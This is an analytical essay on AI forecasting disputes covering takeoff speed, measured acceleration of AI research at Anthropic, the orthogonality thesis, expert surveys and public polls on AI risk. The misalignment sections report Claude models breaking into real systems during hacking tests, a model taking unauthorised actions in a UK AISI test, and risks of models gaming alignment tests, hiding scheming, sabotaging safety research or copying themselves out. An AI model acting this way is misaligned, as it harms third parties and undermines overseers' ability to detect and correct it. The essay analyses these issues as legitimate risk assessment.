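Since 2025, people who judged AI's future by its failures have expected too little, as n+1 did when it predicted a stall. METR's developers made the opposite error about AI's present value, overestimating it because they relied on their own impressions. A high benchmark score could mislead people in the same way. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, avoided both mistakes. In an earlier experiment, he tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task he set, but he still forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

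Everyday experience may become a worse guide to what AI can do as AI improves. Mowshowitz thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most ordinary purposes, yet Fable completed about twice as many freelance projects. Someone who uses AI to draft emails and look things up could switch from Opus to Fable and reasonably conclude that progress had stopped.

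## Would powerful AI bring a fast takeoff?

Two people can agree about AI's near-term power, for example that it will match skilled workers at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and still disagree about takeoff speed. One might expect AI in 2032 to be a useful technology that companies are still learning to use. The other might expect it to be far more capable than any human by then, and to have produced inventions that would otherwise have taken a century.

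Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks this disagreement now underlies most of the others about AI risk. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people once argued over whether human-level AI was a century away or perhaps only 20 years, but that today even people who aren't very worried about AI often expect it within five or ten years. She suspects these people think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

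She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months with little visible effect, then produce centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI can't improve itself that quickly until robots and factories are automated too, but that the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Her impression, for which she cites no survey, is that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or AI to do no more than keep it from slowing down. The disagreement matters because a country six months ahead in AI might be centuries ahead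 in weapons on the fast view, but only slightly ahead on the sceptical one.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The argument for a fast takeoff starts from a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI systems do part of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. That research produces a better AI system, which does more of the work or does it faster, so the next improvement comes sooner.

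A loop of this kind can speed up, hold steady or fade. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into two years, up to some physical limit. If every doubling takes 12 months, progress is rapid but never explodes. If each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. The pattern depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

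In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help researchers would need from AI to double the pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers mostly improve the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast once she allows for uncertainty.

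Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling progress in methods takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep helping more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at a company moving twice as fast overall must now be getting about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done, although METR's trial with programmers is a reason to distrust such reports.

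### What could slow the loop down

Computing power is the easiest limit to quantify. Karthik Tadepalli uses a similar equation, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. With the same computers, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives less than 13 times. A shortage of computing power wouldn't stop the loop, but each extra AI researcher would contribute less than the one before. Companies can copy software immediately, but they have to wait for chips and power stations.

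Some steps may also be impossible to speed up, such as a training run that takes weeks or an experiment in the physical world. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, considers what happens if faster coding can't make up for slow work elsewhere. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, then even instant code could at most double their output. If AI could speed up 90 percent of the work without limit, their output could rise at most tenfold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

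It might also be research judgment, which includes deciding which ideas deserve an experiment. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work give some reason to think that AI is still weak here. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the October test, which gave six models 11 tasks, as "not yet". But those tasks included designing graphics and drafting short articles, so the results are an imperfect guide to how well the same models would improve an AI system.

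Slow diffusion differs from the other brakes because an AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training it, even if hospitals take another 20 years to adopt it. Slow adoption by hospitals is therefore a reason to expect slow effects on medicine, but hardly any reason to doubt a fast takeoff inside a laboratory. It would slow the laboratory only if the company needed its customers' money to buy more chips.

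### Normal technology or abnormal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rests much of its case on diffusion. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes invention (such as a language model), innovation (such as a code editor built on one), and diffusion. He warns of a big gap between models and products.

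"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from people putting it to use, so its effects would be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". It reports that most of about 50 systems for predicting individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, used statistical techniques that were decades old. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to limit the risk at each stage, while the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

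Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a feedback loop might let AI improve AI methods without limit, but they think it more likely that AI's share of the research will rise gradually. They add that more research doesn't always mean more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. They also doubt that AI has much room to surpass people in some important areas. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

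The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions even though hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for sepsis. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The paper also argues that the long delay in driverless cars may only show how much data AI needed at the time, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The group sees no reason why the best humans should mark the limit of what is possible.

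Members of the two camps later published a joint statement, but their original texts already overlapped more than the titles suggest. The AI Futures Project also expects AI's role in research to grow without a sudden jump. It compares this growth to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down.

| Claim | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become far more advanced than it is today | Yes | Yes |
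| AI's share of AI research will rise without a sudden jump | Yes | Yes, but very steeply |
| Self-improvement will take AI far beyond people | Doubtful | Yes, starting within 2 to 10 years |
| Fast progress in laboratories would soon change the world | No, people must first adopt it | Yes, through a few key adopters |
| Monitoring and other outside controls are useful | Yes, as a main defence | Yes, but only while AI is near human level |

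Both sides may be right about adoption, since a hospital can take years to approve a system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones. Their main disagreement is about what a very capable AI could do before most organisations have adopted it. If it could speed up its own development and then help its owners get round regulations and other obstacles, as the AI Futures Project expects, slow adoption would offer little protection. Progress inside the laboratory would matter much less if each organisation had to test the AI and give it authority before it could act there.

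Neither view depends on how good any one model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They suggested that readers persuaded by that disappointment might not have understood the thesis, which is about how technology changes society.

### How the date and the speed affect each other

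People who agree on when powerful AI will arrive can disagree about how fast the takeoff will be, but some combinations of views are more consistent than others. In the slow takeoff Cotra describes, AI has to automate factories and chip production before the loop can run at full strength, so physical signs would appear before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking. Someone who expects that milestone in 2028, followed by a gradual takeoff, should expect factories to be much more automated by about 2027. If they aren't, that person should expect either a later milestone or a faster takeoff. The lack of visible change is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, which could begin with software inside a company.

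Cotra also thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably expect the milestone to come later. Presumably this is because a weak loop would also give researchers less help in reaching it.

Different definitions of AGI can create a false link between expecting AGI soon and expecting a slow takeoff. Cotra points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2032. One uses "AGI" to mean a very good assistant, which they expect in 2027. The other uses it to mean a system that can do all research, which they expect in 2030. They appear to predict takeoffs of five years and two years, although they may expect the same events.

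### What forecasters expected before the 2026 evidence

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

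Expert panellists predicted what share of the problems the best model would solve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, reaching the 2030 forecast years early. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, three of which earlier models had already solved between them. The experts clearly underestimated progress on the test, but a programming score can't show whether AI is speeding up research.

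Other answers suggested that the experts expected large changes spread over many years. They expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17 percent a year, though better chips would get more computing out of each gigawatt. They gave a 50 percent chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2032, and only a 5 percent chance of this by the end of 2027.

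Some panellists expected high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction because they saw a financial bubble. Others expected them because they thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Matching forecasts about money or construction can therefore be mistaken for agreement about what AI will do. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked more directly about the consequences of faster AI research.

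### Has AI research started to speed up?

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

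The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure close to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

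Even so, the result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz also explained that outsiders could have missed the change because the models Anthropic had released were consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, while its unreleased models pointed to a lasting acceleration.

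Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers, so readers can't check it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the finding was about "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and results that are easy to check. Progress on messier work, including research judgment, may have been slower.

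METR was even less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that computing power for experiments matters too. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computers, and when he allows for this, AI's share falls below half. In his equation, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour with the same computers, but only twice the labour if the computers double as well. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will depend more on how many chips Anthropic can get.

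METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with other material. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data support a faster pace, but the compounding is an assumption. A company that has doubled its pace once might speed up again, stay at the new pace or slow down as ideas become harder to find.

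Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a better model, which may not speed up even when most of the coding does. The report also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

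On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan translated Stephen Morris's (2026) Financial Times interview under a headline that means "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves". That headline sounds exaggerated given the 88 percent figure. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research by itself.

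Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI's help may only have kept the laboratory from slowing down. The pace may also have picked up since the report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

### A safety threshold that joins two claims

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Either a present fact or a forecast can therefore satisfy the speed condition.

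This makes sense as a precaution, because a company that waited to measure a doubling might have little time left to respond. But if Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold, readers can't tell from that alone which claim is true. Cotra and Anthropic both concluded that the company had met the threshold, but they disagreed about whether progress had already doubled. Cotra thought METR's report showed that it had. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed.

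The measured speedup had been close to a factor of 2 for months. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

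How fast research is going is also separate from how dangerous current models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

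## Would powerful AI be misaligned?

A fast takeoff would leave people less time to correct a misaligned AI, but it is no reason to expect misalignment. How capable an AI system is and what goals it has are separate questions. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one that scores best for its own side. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the program will use the same skill to get itself checkmated.

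People who assess AI risk already use this separation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts its findings into means, motive and opportunity. Roughly, means are what the AI can do, motive is whether it has goals its developers don't want, and opportunity is what its access and supervision allow.

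### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not prove

The best-known argument for separating intelligence from goals is in Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

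The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone wouldn't stop a machine from harming people. Many people hope it would, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that harming people is wrong. Some philosophers defend a version of this hope because they think that moral truths exist and that any fully rational being who recognised them would have a motive to act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could have all these skills, understand human morality perfectly, and use that understanding only to manipulate people.

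But the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely an AI is to have bad goals. It allows for a superintelligent AI with kind goals, and it counts against the popular assumption that a very clever machine would naturally want to dominate.

A programmer can reverse a chess program's goal because the scoring is a separate component. A language model has no such component, and the same training shapes both its abilities and whatever goals it has, so the two may be linked in practice. A more capable model may better understand what people want from it, but it may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. We need evidence about training to judge whether bad goals are likely.

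### From a capable system to a disaster

A disaster caused by misalignment requires at least four things besides capability. The AI must act as an agent, its goals must differ from ours in a way that matters, it must gain from acquiring power, and people must fail to correct it in time. Someone can expect extremely powerful AI and still reject any of these premises.

Some experts reject the first premise. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal, and that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If so, people could have a machine that answers any scientific question but never tries to bring anything about. Toner raises this possibility in asking whether AI will remain a tool. The main reply is that companies already sell agents, because a system that does a whole job saves more work than one that gives advice. An agent in this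 sense only has to keep choosing actions that bring some result closer, and doesn't need desires like ours. However, an agent that works on a task for an afternoon may have no plans for next year, and the other premises are much more worrying for an AI that plans that far ahead.

The second premise also faces a serious objection. Developers choose how to train a model, the model learns from an enormous record of what people value, and today's models mostly do what users ask, so it isn't clear why a more capable model would turn out differently. The usual answer is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model with the goal of being helpful and one with the goal of getting high marks will act alike until they meet a case that the marker can't check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report scores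 on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests.

There is also direct evidence of goals going wrong on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models departed from what people wanted, but this was still far from a hostile plan, since they were pursuing a task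 that people had given them.

The third premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an agent wants, it will usually find it useful to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged, and gain money, information and influence. Critics answer that this depends heavily on the goal. An AI that has to book a flight gains nothing by controlling the airline, and trying to take power uses resources and is likely to fail. The argument is stronger for open-ended goals, such as increasing a company's profits over ten years, and for systems so capable that the attempt would probably succeed. Developers have commercial reasons to build such systems. But even if power would be useful to an AI, training might have made it unwilling to seek power.

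As for the fourth premise, people own the computers that AI runs on and can switch them off, and early failures would presumably warn them before a disaster. The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic found the first three break-ins only after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search missed some transcripts, so a break-in from January came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. Cotra adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. The companies did correct course, but they were slow to notice the problem even though the models had apparently not hidden what they were doing, and being able to switch an AI off helps only if people know they have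 a reason to.

### Danger without misalignment

Powerful AI could be dangerous even if all four premises were false. A criminal or a hostile government could misuse an AI that does what they want. An AI could also cause harm by accident, through a mistake or a lack of skill, without aiming at anything its developers would reject. Powerful AI could also concentrate power, because a ruler or a company with obedient AI workers, officials and soldiers might no longer need the cooperation of people who could refuse. Aligning AI better with a user's wishes would not prevent misuse or a concentration of power, and might make both easier.

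Some respondents to Field's survey were sceptical about misalignment but worried about other risks from AI. One thought the most pressing risk came from "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A survey with questions only about rogue AI could record these people as unconcerned.

The line between an accident and misalignment is harder to draw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defines a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The definition excludes honest mistakes. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz mostly welcomes the definition but relays an objection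 from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI might carelessly train another model or start further agents, and those could be misaligned even if the first AI was not.

The break-ins show why the classification matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, had blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not what Claude would do on seeing signs that they were real, which is the question about its goals. Misconfiguration also can't explain the series of unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, because the testers had deliberately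 given it internet access.

### What Field's experts believed

In a 2025 survey, Field asked about several of the premises separately. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

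The table gives the share who agreed with seven of the statements and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
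| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last figure, reported as 78 percent in the abstract, is the survey's best-known result. A respondent could agree with the statement without expecting AI to be misaligned. A person can think researchers should be concerned about a risk that is very unlikely, and someone worried only about misuse could agree too, because the statement isn't specific to misalignment.

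The groups differed much more on the premise about correction than on the one about power. On average, safety researchers were far more doubtful than the others that people could always turn AI off, but only slightly more likely to expect drives for self-preservation. Their averages are rough, though, because the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

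Field found that many experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The abstract states that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the detailed results, this was the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with established ideas in their own field. For example, 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

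People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Scalable oversight, for example, means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with the term, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But worry may also lead people to read about safety, and knowing a term is different from knowing the idea. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the name of the argument for expecting them.

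Field also had respondents read one of four short texts between two rounds of the statements. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None clearly changed people's views. The test was weak, since only 87 people continued past the reading and a few pages may be too little to change a considered opinion.

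### Are the two clusters bundles or world views?

The beliefs within each of Field's clusters, "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent", partly support one another. For example, a tool with no goals of its own won't resist being turned off, which removes one major way AI could cause a catastrophe.

Other links look more like bundling. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was highly correlated with other beliefs in the survey, yet when AGI arrives has little bearing on whether people could turn it off. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. People may want AGI because they think it is controllable, or the reverse, and the survey results don't show which.

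The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Of the respondents, 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

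Some respondents may have been thinking of different kinds of AI. One described current language models as lacking motives, while another complained that sceptics assume the warnings are only about language models. Both could be right, since the first was talking about present systems and the second about future ones. A better survey would ask respondents to suppose that an AI had long-term goals of its own, and then ask whether people could still turn it off. Respondents who think AI is controllable because it is a tool without its own goals should become less confident. Those who didn't might have a separate reason for thinking people could turn the AI off, or might be rejecting every claim associated with the other side.

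### A low-risk verdict that depends on weakness

Anthropic's August report shows how claims about a model's goals and claims about its abilities can depend on each other in a safety assessment. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including an internal-only model called Model 2. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic considers whether a model could use its access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe later, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

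Anthropic calculates the risk from each form of misalignment as the probability that it occurs, times its expected harm, times the fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. It can't measure these quantities directly, so it argues for eight claims instead. The first is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to scheme without leaving signs that Anthropic would notice.

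Much of the argument about the models' goals depends on this claim about their abilities. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, but this is much less reassuring if the models are good at hiding it. According to Mowshowitz, the report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the claim about abilities were false. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, since it did not find the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

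Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

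METR thought that the models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had shown they would never try. The first judgment is about capability and the second is about alignment, so someone could reassure or alarm readers by reporting only one of them.

The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, whereas METR also had extensive private data for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

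If a model is judged to be low-risk only because its capabilities are limited, that judgment stops holding as its capabilities grow. Suppose the chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. If its goals and the company's safeguards stay the same, the risk becomes a hundred times greater. In practice, the safeguards may also become less effective, because a more capable model may be better at evading them.

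The evidence about goals, too, may weaken if more capable models are better at recognising tests. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might undermine the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists the same concern among its limitations and adds that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company explained that its claims together still implied a very low risk, but that it had become less certain of them.

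The July models were three months old when METR published its review. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the verdict does not cover. They may also be safe, but Anthropic would have to show it again, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A longer-lasting verdict would need evidence about a model's goals that does not depend on the model being too weak to deceive its testers. Such evidence might come from tools that read the model's internal computations. Anthropic mentions these tools in its definition of misalignment, but notes that sufficiently powerful ones may not yet exist.

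## What do opinion polls about AI risk measure?

Pollsters usually ask the public a few short questions about AI, so a single percentage can combine views on several claims. In September and October 2026, pollsters reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity, and 64 percent thought it was developing too fast. These figures come from different questions, and none is the share of Americans who expect a disaster.

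### Two questions with one answer

A double-barrelled question covers two things but allows only one answer. There is an example in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), for which the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 American adults whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous". The question's examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure.

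Someone who thinks only that a fraudster might write threatening emails with a chatbot would say yes, and so would someone who expects terrorists to make a plague with AI's help. The word "used" suggests misuse, but "blackmailing users" could also describe misalignment, in which an AI system threatens the people it works for. Because the question says "could", a person who sees only a tiny chance of any of this can also say yes.

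A pollster could ask four questions instead, each with answers ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certain":

1. How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will be able to guide someone without scientific training through making a biological weapon?
2. How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon?
3. How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, criminals will use AI to blackmail thousands of people?
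4. How likely is it that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will blackmail someone when nobody has told it to?

The first question is about what AI will be able to do, the next two are about misuse, and the last is about misalignment. Someone who thinks the third almost certain and the fourth almost impossible would just answer yes to the original question. But the four questions take longer to ask, and many people would be guessing when they answered the first.

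### Answers with a reason attached

A single answer option in a poll can also combine several claims. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and favoured a pause in development to reduce the risks. Another 31 percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The first answer combines a judgment about today's AI with a recommendation, so someone who finds chatbots nearly useless but wants a pause can't choose the pause without also calling AI good enough.

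*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll with the same problem. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither answer suits a voter who wants rapid progress to advance medicine. *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (Research!America, 2026) describes a choice between saying that AI has tremendous potential to improve life and saying that it presents significant risks. In 2026, 43 percent chose the potential and 49 percent the risks, although a person can believe both.

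A question can also take a disputed claim for granted. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 35.6 percent of Americans agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Someone who doubts the benefits can only disagree, which is the same answer given by someone who accepts the benefits but thinks the risks are greater. The researchers also asked about the opposite claim, that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 49.5 percent disagreed. A reader who sees both results is less likely to be misled by the slant of either question.

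### When "concerned" stands in for "likely"

In polls of the public, as in Field's survey of experts, people's level of concern is a poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone may reasonably be very concerned, just as most of us would refuse to board a plane with a 2 percent chance of crashing.

The amount of concern also depends on how pollsters ask about it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 80 percent of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47 percent selected "concerned". Public opinion is unlikely to have moved 33 points so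 quickly. Many people who say they are somewhat concerned when asked directly may choose a milder word, such as "cautious", when they can pick from a list.

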